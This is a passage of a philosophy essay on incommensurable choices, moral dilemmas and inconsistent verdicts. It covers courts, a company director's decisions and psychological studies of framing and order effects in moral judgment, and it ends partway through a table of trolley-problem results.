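Perhaps the director doesn't know which plan is better. Donald Regan holds that if we describe any two things fully enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, answers with a choice where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste rocky road ice cream and mango sorbet, and neither tastes better to you. Adding marshmallows improves the ice cream, but it still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet. Since you are the authority on what tastes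 good to you right now, there seems to be no hidden fact about which is tastier. Chang admits that few important choices are like this. The director doesn't have the same authority on what is good for her drivers, and she may well be missing facts, such as how often the clinic's patients start drinking again. She should look for those facts before concluding that neither plan is better.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

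Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. On his view, a person uses reason to determine which options are eligible and then simply picks one at will, and he understood Captain Vere's choice in a similar way. Chang thinks that two options can be comparable without being better, worse or equal, and she calls such options "on a par". In her example, Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad painter she invented. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. She concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too, even though neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

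In *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, Boot (2008) replies that small steps can create a new problem. Suppose one career scores 5 for salary and 10 for working environment, and another scores 1 and 5. The second is worse in both respects, so nobody has to weigh salary against environment. But if we raise its salary score one point at a time until it passes 5, each career is better in one respect, and we can compare them overall only by trading salary against environment. This is a good objection because the two sides disagree about whether such trades are possible.

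Whether the plans are on a par or incomparable hardly matters to the director, because, as Boot points out, parity and incomparability have the same consequences for choice. She may choose either plan, but her choice still matters because the plans will affect people very differently. Chang has argued that nobody can justify a choice between incomparable options. That is true if a justified choice has to be at least as good as every alternative. On a weaker standard, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximization, it only has to be no worse than any alternative, and both plans meet that standard.

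John Broome thinks vagueness explains why sometimes neither of two options seems better. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) compares each option in a continuous series with a fixed one. Here the series could be leaves of every length from a day to a year, and the fixed option could be the desk plan. Suppose a year's leave is better than the desk plan and a day's leave is worse. Between them is a zone in which neither seems better. On what Broome calls the *hard* reading, it is false throughout this zone that the leave is better, and false that the desk plan is. On the *soft* reading, both claims are neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with a little hair is bald.

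Broome's case for the soft reading relies on his "collapsing principle": if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. The zone should have blurred edges, since it is hard to believe that a single extra day could make the leave better than the desk plan. On the hard reading, it would be false at the upper edge that the desk plan is better, and unsettled whether the leave is. But the principle then implies that the leave is better, which contradicts its being unsettled. The hard reading therefore requires sharp edges.

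Broome supports the principle with the custom of naming each new suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. Suppose the candidates are Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is greater. Then you should choose Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must be greater. But Exe might only be the safer choice, since nobody could truly say you had passed over a greater candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have found many counterexamples to the principle. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, calls the formal considerations for the soft reading inconclusive. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without the principle.

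### Three kinds of open decision

Reasons underdetermine a choice when they permit more than one option without settling which to take. Marmor asks whether courts must treat like cases alike in such choices. He confines himself to courts because they have to decide, and because the decisions of higher courts often make law. Where reasons settle a case, he thinks the principle of treating like cases alike is unnecessary, since the same reasons will lead to the same ruling in the next like case. Where they don't, two courts can rule differently on like cases without either being wrong.

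His first example is a prison sentence. Suppose any term from 8 to 12 years would be a proportionate punishment for an armed robbery, and no reason favours one term within this range over another. One court gives a robber 10 years. Another court then gives 12 years to a second robber whose crime is the same in every relevant respect.

The second example is a choice between incommensurable options, which for Marmor do not include options on a par. One ruling would do more for economic efficiency and somewhat less for the environment, and the other would do the reverse. We can imagine a court deciding whether to let a paper mill on a river run as it is or make it install an expensive filter.

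The third example is a borderline case of a moral concept. A teacher encourages a struggling pupil by slightly exaggerating his achievements. At some point such exaggeration becomes dishonest, but nobody can say exactly where. If a court has to rule on a borderline exaggeration, the meaning of "dishonest" will not settle the answer.

### The second robber's complaint

The second robber's complaint is that an equally guilty man will be free two years earlier, and nobody can tell him why. This is a complaint about comparative justice. He can't say that 12 years is too long, because by assumption it isn't.

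Marmor accepts that if judges are free to depart from the earlier sentence, a robber who gets 12 years may reasonably suspect the judge of prejudice. A rule of uniformity would help dispel that suspicion and publicly affirm that the law treats people as equals. But Marmor thinks that concerns about appearances are usually weak. Published reasons and appeals may reassure people more effectively, and a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases.

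This underestimates how well free choices can hide prejudice. Suppose a judge gives 12 years to each of ten foreign robbers and 8 years to each of ten local ones, all guilty of the same crime. If she chose between the two terms at random with equal odds, the chance of this exact pattern would be about 1 in a million. Publishing her reasons would not expose her, because she could truthfully write each time that the sentence was within the range. If a rule required her to start from 10 years, she would have to invent a difference to justify each of the twenty sentences, and an appeal court could examine them all.

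Moreover, even a weak reason is enough when no reason opposes it. If no reason favours 12 years over 10, then a slight gain in reassurance or fairness should decide the sentence. Marmor answers that uniformity takes away some of the discretion we need judges to have. But a judge can use her discretion to respond to differences between robberies and still give the same sentence when she finds none.

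Uniformity would not remove the arbitrariness, though. If the first court had happened to choose 12 years, every later robber would get 12 as well. The precedent would explain why they were all treated alike, but not why they got 12 years instead of 8. So the second robber has a fair complaint, but a much smaller one than if his sentence had been too long.

Marmor's other argument for uniformity is that people rely on earlier rulings. He finds it partly circular, since people can't legitimately expect courts to follow earlier decisions unless courts already have a practice of doing so. The law may still have reason to start such a practice where predictability is useful, but Marmor doubts that it is useful in sentencing. Taxes should be predictable so that people can plan, while people don't need to plan around the sentence for robbery. This is a good answer to a robber who says he was counting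 on 10 years, but it doesn't address the second robber's complaint, which is only that another man got 10.

### Mills and patients

Predictability matters more to the owner of a mill, who may have bought the site because a court let a similar mill run without a filter. But Marmor gives two reasons for letting courts experiment. First, the effects of a ruling may take decades to appear, and different rulings on similar mills let people compare the results if somebody monitors them. Second, communities may have different preferences. One town may care more about its river and another about its jobs, just as a person can care deeply about being an academic rather than a banker even if the two careers are incommensurable. Marmor notes that in most federal systems courts don't have to follow the courts of other regions.

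These are good reasons for environmental rulings to vary, but poor ones for varying prison sentences. Few people would accept two extra years in prison so that researchers could compare results, and the second robber doesn't belong to a community that prefers longer terms. Marmor calls his conclusion very inconclusive, because the balance differs from one kind of case to another.

In Boot's main example, a health authority has only enough money to treat 500 of 1,000 patients, so some will lose out whatever it decides. Half of the patients are seriously ill and would each gain the equivalent of one year in good health from treatment. The others are less ill and would each gain two. Treating those in greater need produces 500 healthy years, and treating those who benefit more produces 1,000. Boot argues that there is no impartial way to weigh need against benefit in this case, so neither policy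 can be fully justified. If two neighbouring regions choose differently, a seriously ill patient may be refused treatment that she would have received a few miles away. Neither region has necessarily made a mistake, but on Boot's view neither can fully justify its choice to her.

### Different choices and incompatible verdicts

The director can judge in both March and September that either plan is permitted and still choose differently each time, as she could with the two confidences she heard in March and May. The correct verdict in both cases is that she may choose either plan, so incommensurability doesn't refute the claim that like cases have the same correct verdict.

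Suppose instead that she told the first driver she was required to send him on leave, and the second that she was required to move him to a desk job. If both plans were permitted, both statements were false. She could have made the same choices and truthfully told each driver that she had picked one of two acceptable plans.

How much we can infer from a judge's record therefore depends on what she claimed. If her *verdicts* clash in 30 of 100 separate pairs of like cases, she is wrong in at least 15 percent of the 200 cases, by the *d*/2 bound. If she only *chose* differently in those 30 pairs, and each choice was open, she may have made no mistakes. But if she announced each of those 60 open choices as the only acceptable one, she was wrong in 60 of the 200 cases, or 30 percent.

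Different choices in equivalent cases can still reveal an error if we know roughly how far apart two acceptable answers can be. Suppose we believe that the range of proportionate sentences for a robbery is no more than four years wide, but we don't know where it begins. If two equivalent robberies receive sentences of 7 and 12 years, at least one sentence is wrong, because they are five years apart. Sentences of 10 and 12 years could both fall within the range, so we can't infer an error from the difference between them.

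On Broome's reading, it may be neither true nor false that the leave is better, and so neither true nor false that it is required. The director still can't claim that the leave was required in March and the desk job was required in September, because however we make "better" precise, either the same plan is better in both cases or neither plan is better in either.

The teacher's case raises the same issue, because "this was dishonest" sounds like a verdict, not a choice. If one court says that honesty forbids the exaggeration and another says that honesty allows an identical one, they contradict each other, and neither has good grounds for its claim. Marmor's claim that neither court is wrong is more plausible if each is only deciding where the law will draw the line. Even then, a court that calls a small exaggeration dishonest can't clear a larger one that is otherwise the same. Criminal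 courts can avoid many of these decisions by treating borderline acts as outside the offence, but Marmor points out that it is also unclear where the borderline begins.

Anyone accused of inconsistency could now reply that the reasons allowed either choice. We can test this excuse by asking whether they would have accepted the opposite choices. If the director really thinks that both plans were acceptable, she should be willing to tell the second driver that he could just as well have had the leave. The excuse doesn't help her with Ines and Tomasz. If reporting a danger and keeping quiet were both permitted, she had no ground for giving Tomasz a written warning.

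### Trading down one step at a time

Suppose the director first arranges 27 weeks' leave for a driver. She then replaces it with the desk plan, which is no worse. Before he starts, the clinic offers her a place for 26 weeks, and she accepts because this is no worse than the desk plan. The driver now has a week less than he had at the beginning, and nobody has gained anything. In Chang's version, a person trades a cup of hot tea for a cup of coffee and then trades the coffee for a cup of lukewarm tea. If 27 weeks is A+, the desk plan is B and 26 weeks is A, the steps are:

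| Swap | Is the new option worse than the one given up? |
|---|---|
| A+ for B | No |
| B for A | No |
| Overall, A+ for A | Yes |

The director can consistently hold that B is permitted when the alternative is A+, that A is permitted when the alternative is B, and that A is forbidden when A+ is available. She also hasn't treated like cases differently, because her options were different each time. If something has gone wrong, it is in the series of choices.

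In a single choice like this, the possible loss is limited. If leaves of 15 to 40 weeks are neither better nor worse than the desk plan, repeated swaps could reduce the driver's leave from 40 weeks to 15, but not to 14, because that would be worse than the desk plan. Chang worries that the same thing could happen with many other goods, until a person's life was barely worth living.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies. Broome thinks there is no puzzle if the person has changed her mind and repudiated her earlier choice. That seems right if the director comes to regret giving up the leave and can now get at most 26 weeks, but wrong if she knew all along that the second offer was coming. Nien-hê Hsieh replies that constant switching often defeats the purpose of the options. A driver who keeps moving between the clinic and the desk will neither recover nor learn the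 job. This reply applies to options like treatments and careers, but not to ones like cups of tea.

Chang has also argued that when options are on a par, a person may choose either one, but only if the choice fits her previous ones. Boot answers that a person choosing between incomparable options can avoid the loss in the same way, so this is no reason to prefer parity to incomparability. Both Chang and Boot could adopt a modest rule against accepting something worse than what one freely gave up, unless something relevant has changed. Under this rule, the director may not accept 26 weeks, but she may keep the desk plan or return to 27 weeks. Earlier choices can therefore rule out some later ones without requiring her to choose the same thing every time.

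This rule doesn't help the second robber, because the two sentences belong to different men and nobody exchanged a 10-year sentence for a 12-year one. But permitted decisions about different people can still have bad results together. If one court makes an upstream mill buy a filter and another lets a downstream mill pollute the same river, the town below both mills may still get dirty water, and the first mill will have spent its money for very little. The second court should treat the upstream filter as one of the facts of its case.

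### Can a commitment settle the matter?

Chang thinks that people can create reasons when their existing reasons don't settle a choice. She distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts such as what treatment would do for the driver, from *will-based* reasons, which a person creates by committing herself to something. If the leave and the desk plan are on a par in March, the director can commit the firm to treating drivers who drink. That commitment will give her a new reason to choose the leave in September.

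On Chang's view, will-based reasons come into play only when the given reasons fail to settle the choice. This avoids the worst of the worry that people could make a foolish plan sensible just by adopting it. It is still odd that the director could create a reason by deciding and remove it by changing her mind. *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2010) argues against the related view that intending to do something is a reason to do it.

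Anders Herlitz raises a more technical objection to theories with two steps like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they violate a principle called Basic Contraction Consistency, which says, roughly, that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when some of the others are removed. Suppose the director commits herself to ruling out any plan that is worse than another on offer, then choosing whichever remaining plan can start soonest. The 26-week leave can start on Monday, the desk job on Tuesday and the 27-week leave on Wednesday. If all three are available, she rules out the 26-week leave because the extra week of treatment is well worth the wait, and she chooses the desk job because it starts before the 27-week leave. If the 27-week leave is then withdrawn, she no longer has grounds to rule out the 26-week leave, so she chooses it over the desk job, even though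 the only plan withdrawn was one she wasn't going to choose.

Her commitment would also lead her through the bad sequence, because the desk job starts before the 27-week leave and the 26-week leave starts before the desk job. Herlitz acknowledges that further conditions on the second step might prevent this. The modest rule against trading down would prevent it here.

A personal commitment is also a poor answer to someone else's complaint. If the second robber's judge says she has committed herself to severity, the robber can reply that the first robber's judge had made no such commitment. Published sentencing guidelines are a better answer because they apply to both judges and defendants can cite them. They also make it legitimate to expect similar sentences, which removes the circularity Marmor found in arguments from expectation.

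A long series of earlier decisions may have some weight even without a commitment. Marmor allows that coherence can support a ruling when many past decisions point the same way. Suppose courts have often protected customers from unfair liability waivers in standard contracts, because the company knows more and has more bargaining power. Those decisions don't settle how much a customer should pay for breaking such a contract, but a limit on the payment would fit well with them. One or two decisions are not enough, because any two that don't contradict each other can be made to fit together by adding assumptions. The director's choice in March therefore gives her very little reason to choose the leave again in September, whereas 20 years of sending drivers to the clinic might give her a good one.

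## Moral dilemmas: whether conflicting duties excuse inconsistent verdicts

The director could give her driver either the leave or the desk job without wronging anyone. One of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had a worse choice. He had lost his brother in the German offensive of 1940 and wanted to join the Free French forces, but he lived with his mother and was her only consolation. He believed both that he ought to go and that he ought to stay. If he was right about both, and neither duty outweighed the other, he faced a moral dilemma, a situation in which a person ought to do each of two acts but cannot do both.

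The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* observes that someone in a moral dilemma seems condemned to do wrong whatever they do. This distinguishes a dilemma from a choice between incommensurable options, where either is permitted, and from a choice whose right answer nobody can work out. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, adds that a decision can fail to be a dilemma even when it is so painful that no sane person would survive it undamaged, because one of the acts may not be wrong.

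The student's two duties were of different kinds, so a philosopher might try to rank them. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, so she can't decide by ranking her duties.

The argument from error rests on the assumption that "required" and "forbidden" can't both be correct verdicts on like cases. If there are moral dilemmas, that assumption is false, and someone who told one such student that he must join and another that he must not might have been right both times.

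### Deriving a contradiction

Let *A* be joining the Free French and *B* staying with his mother, and let O mean "he ought to", as before. The best-known argument against dilemmas runs:

1. O*A*.
2. O*B*.
3. He cannot do both *A* and *B*.
4. If O*A* and O*B*, then O(*A* and *B*).
5. If he ought to do something, he can do it.
6. So O(*A* and *B*), from 1, 2 and 4.
7. So it is not the case that O(*A* and *B*), from 3 and 5.

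Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines is false. Opponents of dilemmas conclude that lines 1 to 3 are never all true. In his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, Bernard Williams rejected line 4, the principle of agglomeration. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead rejected line 5, that "ought" implies "can".

*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) quotes Williams's argument that nobody who faces conflicting duties and understands his situation thinks he ought to do *both* acts. Such a person thinks he ought to do *each* of them, just as he can do each but can't do both. Williams also held that facts, not logic, produce the conflict. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter or abandon his expedition against Troy. Williams redescribes the apparent contradiction that he both ought and ought not to kill her as a conflict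 between a duty to further the expedition and a duty to refrain from killing. Agamemnon could have fulfilled both duties if no goddess had been delaying the fleet.

Rejecting agglomeration altogether blocks some reasonable inferences. In an example that Beirlaen takes from John Horty, Smith ought by law to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. It should follow that he ought to perform alternative service, but the usual proof needs agglomeration to combine the two duties into "fight or serve, and don't fight". Beirlaen proposes combining duties only when the person can fulfil both, which restores the inference about Smith but still blocks line 6.

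The restricted rule also has a problem, related to what van der Torre and Tan call van Fraassen's paradox. In standard deontic logic, if the student ought to join, then he ought to join or steal a car. He can stay at home and steal a car, so Beirlaen's rule lets us combine this second duty with his duty to stay. He then ought to stay at home and either join or steal a car. But he can't join if he stays, so he can fulfil the combined duty only by stealing a car. A defender of dilemmas therefore also has to restrict the inference from "join" to "join or steal a car".

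Opponents also have an argument that uses neither line 4 nor line 5. It relies on the principle that if you ought to do one thing, and doing it necessarily involves another, you ought to do the other too. Staying necessarily involves not joining, so if the student ought to stay, he ought not to join. But in the dilemma he also ought to join, which makes joining both required and forbidden. Standard deontic logic excludes this, because whatever is required is permitted and so not forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the better argument for opponents who want a purely conceptual one.

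Defenders usually deny the principle about what an act involves, and there are independent reasons to doubt it. You can bandage a robbery victim's wounds only if somebody has wounded him, but your duty to bandage them doesn't imply that somebody ought to have wounded him. So the principle isn't true in general. This example is less damaging to the step about the student, because staying at home is a way of failing to join, whereas bandaging a man is not a way of wounding him. Still, as Sayre-McCord says of such arguments, opponents can't settle the matter by insisting on assumptions that defenders reject.

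### Rules that clash by accident

Some philosophers have suspected that any moral code that produces dilemmas must be inconsistent. Ruth Barcan Marcus replied in 1980 by defining a set of rules as consistent if people in at least one possible world could always obey all of them.

In an example adapted from Beirlaen, Mary has promised to meet one friend off a plane due at five and another at a gym at seven. The plane is two hours late and the gym is far from the airport, so she will break one of her promises, although she was not careless in making them. If she had promised to be in both places at seven, many philosophers would say that she had created the problem herself. The rule "keep your promises" is still consistent by Marcus's definition, because everybody could obey it in a world where planes were punctual and nothing else interfered. Williams describes a man whose principles would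 fail this test. He thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting, and no change in the facts would allow him to obey both principles.

The definition shows that a person who accepts a code doesn't contradict herself merely because two of its rules clash in an actual case, but it doesn't help Mary decide where to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences but also tell the court if he commits perjury. The existence of a possible world where clients never lie doesn't help her. Marcus thought a code could still guide action if it included a further principle, which Greenspan (1983) describes as directing people to avoid conflicts. Mary can follow that principle next time by leaving more time between appointments, but Sophie couldn't have followed it because the guard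 created the conflict.

The definition is too easy to satisfy when used to judge inconsistency between cases. "Always report a danger that a colleague confides to you" and "never report a danger that a colleague confides to you" can both be obeyed in a world where nobody confides anything. If we also required the world to include an occasion for following each rule, Mary's rule would still pass, but the two rules about confidences would fail. Even then, the test would apply only to rules. The verdicts "required" and "not required" on a single case contradict each other in every possible world.

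### Regret and the wrong that remains

Williams relied heavily on how people feel after such choices. The student will feel guilty about his mother if he joins and about the war if he stays, and either way we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Guilt is appropriate only if a person has done wrong, so he seems to do wrong whichever he chooses.

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, replies that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which requires only that something good has been lost or something bad has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She intensely regrets the pain but rightly doesn't think she has done wrong. Remorse does include the belief that one has done wrong, but insisting that the student should feel remorse assumes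 what the argument was supposed to prove. Fives (2024) also argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

Mere regret can seem too weak a response to a moral conflict. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, discusses the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which a naval commander drops depth charges on a submarine and kills survivors in the water. The commander thinks he ought to do it, and he is in anguish. Hare agrees that we would think worse of him if he felt no anguish, and that his anguish may contain something more than ordinary regret.

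Hare argues that a good upbringing gives people simple principles and makes them feel bad when they break one, even for a good reason. He imagines smuggling a woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage and lying to the guards. He is quite sure he ought to lie, but he feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he didn't feel guilty. When such principles conflict, he leaves the decision to the critical level of moral thinking.

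This explains the guilt well without assuming that any duty remains unfulfilled. But it doesn't show that guilt is *never* accurate, so a believer in dilemmas can accept Hare's account of the lie and deny that it covers Sophie. Apologies don't settle the question either. The student may owe his mother an apology because he has disappointed her legitimate expectations, and Sayre-McCord points out that people can do that without acting wrongly. According to the abstract of *Fallacies and moral dilemmas*, utilitarians and deontologists both tend to overlook the possibility of resolving a dilemma "with remainder", such as regret.

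### One duty or two?

Hare had heard of a sign outside a Yorkshire church that read "If you have conflicting duties, one of them isn't your duty." On this view, one of the duties facing Sartre's student overrides the other. People who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist don't have to say which. McConnell compares them to historians who have evidence for two incompatible hypotheses and don't know which is true, but have no reason to doubt that one of them is.

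The sign does not help in Sophie's case, because her two duties are the same. Opponents usually say that she had a single duty, to save one child or the other. This is natural when two people are drowning and you can reach only one, since few would say that you acted wrongly by saving her. It is less natural when every option involves doing something terrible. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes situations in which more than one act is required from those in which no available act is permissible, and finds the case against the possibility of the first kind much stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Sartre's student in the first group and Sophie in the second.

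Sayre-McCord offers a moral argument for the single duty. If a theory implies that a person ought to do *A* and ought to do *B* when he can't do both, we can construct another that implies only that he ought to do *A or B* in such cases and otherwise agrees with the first. Any plausible theory will imply that it is unfair to demand the impossible, so the second theory is better by the first theory's own standards. Sayre-McCord considers the objection that this describes a better morality, not the one we have, just as a fairer tax law may not be the actual law. He replies that in morality, unlike in law, discovering that one set of principles is morally better than another gives us a reason to think it was the correct set all along.

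Sayre-McCord is surely right that we shouldn't condemn Sophie, who is the guard's victim. But some defenders of dilemmas would say that she wronged the child she gave up and that nobody should blame her for it. His argument has less force against them, since he counts an act as wrong only if it is a proper ground for condemnation, blame or guilt.

### Choosing differently

If Sartre's student joined the Free French, and a second student in exactly the same position stayed with his mother, would either have made a mistake?

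If the two students face a genuine dilemma, the full assessment of each case is that the student is required to join, is also required to stay, and does wrong whichever he chooses. Both students can accept this assessment and act differently. Each has wronged somebody, but neither has misjudged his situation, and they would not have done less wrong by choosing alike. The same holds for one person who faces the dilemma twice. Those who believe each student has a single duty, which he can fulfill by either joining or staying, also find no mistake, and they find no wrong in either choice.

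One of the students could still be mistaken in several ways. If the duty to his mother overrides the duty to fight, the student who joins has chosen wrongly. Some writers think that a reason can favour one of two acts even when both are wrong, and *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* concentrates on such dilemmas. On this view, a student who acts against that reason has chosen the worse of two wrongs.

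The students may also contradict each other when they explain themselves. If the first says that he went because France mattered more than his mother's happiness, and the second says that he stayed because his mother's happiness mattered more than France, at least one of them is wrong. In a dilemma where neither duty outweighs the other, both are. Hare's demand that a judgment about a conflict must hold for every precisely similar situation applies to these explanations. It doesn't apply to the bare acts of going and staying. (A student who says only that staying was right *for him* is making the kind of claim that Winch made about Captain Vere.)

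When Sophie must choose which of her two children to save, it isn't clear what choosing the same way twice would mean. Two mothers in her position could both save the older child, but if age doesn't matter morally, they gain nothing by making the same choice.

Suppose a judge says of the first student only that he was required to join, and of the second only that he was forbidden to. In a genuine dilemma both statements are true, but each leaves out half of the assessment. To find out whether she has been inconsistent, we can ask her for the other half. If she agrees that the first student was also forbidden to join and the second was also required to, her verdicts are the same. If she denies this, her verdicts are inconsistent and she has misjudged both cases.

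This affects how many errors we can infer from a judge's record. Suppose the earlier judge, whose verdicts clash in 30 of 100 separate pairs, always clashes between "required" and "forbidden". If there are no dilemmas, at least 30 of her 200 verdicts are wrong, as before. If ten of the clashing pairs are dilemmas, the minimum falls to 20 verdicts, or 10 percent. But if she always meant "required *and not forbidden*" or "forbidden *and not required*", she is wrong about both cases in each of those ten pairs, and the minimum rises to 40 verdicts, or 20 percent. Dilemmas do not excuse judging the same act required in one case and optional in its match.

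They do not help the director either. She could say that Tomasz owed the machinist his silence and also owed a warning to the people the machinist was endangering, so he did wrong by speaking. But Ines was in the same position with the driver, so she would have done wrong by speaking too. The director would have to withdraw her verdict that Ines was permitted to speak, and she would still have no grounds for warning only Tomasz.

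### Asking for one answer

Sartre's student came to him for advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), Sartre used the case to express doubt that reasoning could answer such a question. McConnell sees a difficulty in the student's request for people who believe in moral dilemmas. If the student is in one, an adviser can only tell him that he ought to do each of the two acts, which he already believed when he asked.

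The obvious reply is that the student doesn't know whether his dilemma is genuine, and an adviser might notice that one duty overrides the other. McConnell goes too far when he answers that if people must always keep looking for a solution, they have no grounds for thinking that any dilemma is genuine. A doctor can look for a treatment for every patient and still have good reason to believe that some diseases are incurable. Sophie's case also gives some grounds for believing in genuine dilemmas, since it is hard to imagine what an adviser could tell her that would make one child's claim stronger.

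Suppose the student writes to an adviser twice, giving the same facts in different words, and asks her to reply only "join" or "stay". She thinks he is in a genuine dilemma. If she answers "join" to the first letter and "stay" to the second, she can say that each answer named something he really ought to do. But he asked which act to choose over the other, so he will naturally take "join" to mean that joining is better. On that reading, her answers contradict each other, and if neither duty outweighs the other, both are false.

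If she can't add an explanation, she should therefore name the same act both times. Otherwise the student will search his second letter for the fact that changed her mind, and there isn't one. She can name either act, as long as neither is better. Giving the same answer twice avoids misleading him, but it isn't evidence that the answer is correct. If she can add a sentence, she can tell him that she thinks each act is required and that she chose by tossing a coin. She can then give different answers to the two letters without misleading him or contradicting herself.

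She does have to be right about the coin. Suppose she finds that she answers "join" whenever a letter begins with the dead brother and "stay" whenever it begins with the mother. Then the order of the sentences determines her answer, and she is mistaken if she believes she has been weighing the student's duties.

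## What tests of people and language models show about inconsistent verdicts

Psychologists have tested whether real people behave like the adviser whose answer depends on the order of the sentences in a letter. They call it a framing effect when a change in wording or order changes someone's verdict even though the relevant facts stay the same. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because many people ask chatbots for moral advice.

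Such a test can mislead in several ways. The two versions may not be equivalent, so someone can reasonably judge them differently. The test may offer only "do it" and "don't do it" as answers, so a person who thinks both are permitted has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. Answers may also vary just as much when researchers repeat the same wording, in which case the rewording doesn't explain the variation.

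### Asking the same question twice

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how much verdicts vary when nothing relevant changes. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. About a week later, the same people judged the dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle.

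Averaged across the six dilemmas, 14 percent of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, and 54 percent did so on at least one dilemma. If duties never conflict, at least one of the two answers in each reversal is wrong, so by the *d*/2 bound at least 7 percent of all answers were wrong.

If people had changed their verdicts for good reasons, the changes would probably have lasted. But when 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had already reversed a verdict had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 16 percent said thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Carelessness may explain some of the other reversals, since people paid a dollar to fill in an online survey may not treat imaginary deaths as they would real ones.

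Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session with the details rearranged. Participants made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three that divided the group.

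The 14 percent rate of departures from the usual choice measures something different from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's matching figure. Someone who chooses her usual patient 86 percent of the time will give different answers on two randomly picked occasions about 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, and the first had two elderly dependents while the second had one. But the second had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Perhaps neither has the stronger claim. The reasons would then leave the choice open, and someone who chose differently on another day made no mistake, unless she meant each time that the other patient should *not* have the kidney. Participants had to say who should receive the kidney and could not answer "either", so their answers don't show what they meant.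 Their answers also varied more on the pairs they found harder to decide, which is consistent both with an open choice and with uncertainty about which patient had the stronger claim.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The best-known test cases are two versions of the trolley problem. In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *Push*, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting and disapprove of pushing. Philosophers often defend these verdicts with the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing a death as a side effect but forbids causing one as a means to a good end.

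In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged such cases. The cases concerned double effect, whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether an unlucky outcome makes an act worse. Order affected all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which should worry anyone who seeks reflective equilibrium by fitting principles to verdicts.

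In a later experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also tested the effect of wording. They used a version of a famous problem in which a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme is described as either saving 200 or letting 400 die. The philosophers were as susceptible to wording and order as other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues, or a stable opinion before the experiment, were no less susceptible.

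The two descriptions of the disease are about as equivalent as ordinary language allows, though a reader might take "save 200" to mean "save at least 200". The equivalence is even clearer for order effects, because Switch is the same case whatever people read before it. An order effect can still come from good reasoning. A philosopher who has just condemned pushing may notice that diverting the trolley also kills one person to save five, and so condemn that too. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects verdicts only on acts that people normally accept, and only right after an act that they reject. On this account, condemning Push makes people more likely to condemn Switch, but approving of Switch doesn't make them more likely to approve of Push. Perhaps they are surer that pushing is wrong than that diverting is right. But if two philosophers reach opposite verdicts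 on Switch because they read the cases in different orders, at least one of them is mistaken.

Ordinary wavering is less of a problem for experiments that compare groups. If participants are randomly assigned to an order, people who would have changed their answers anyway should be equally common in both groups.

### The two cases side by side

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and two colleagues (2017) tested what people do when they face both cases at once. They replaced the push with a switch that opens a trapdoor and drops a large man in front of the boxcar, so that neither act involved touching anyone. Dropping the man would save five people, and diverting the boxcar would save three. They divided 300 people into three groups. One read only about diverting, and another only about dropping. The third read about standing between two tracks where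 both situations were unfolding, with time to use only one switch.

| Question | Divert | Drop | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting only | 75.5% | – | 24.5% |
| Dropping only | – | 41% | 59% |
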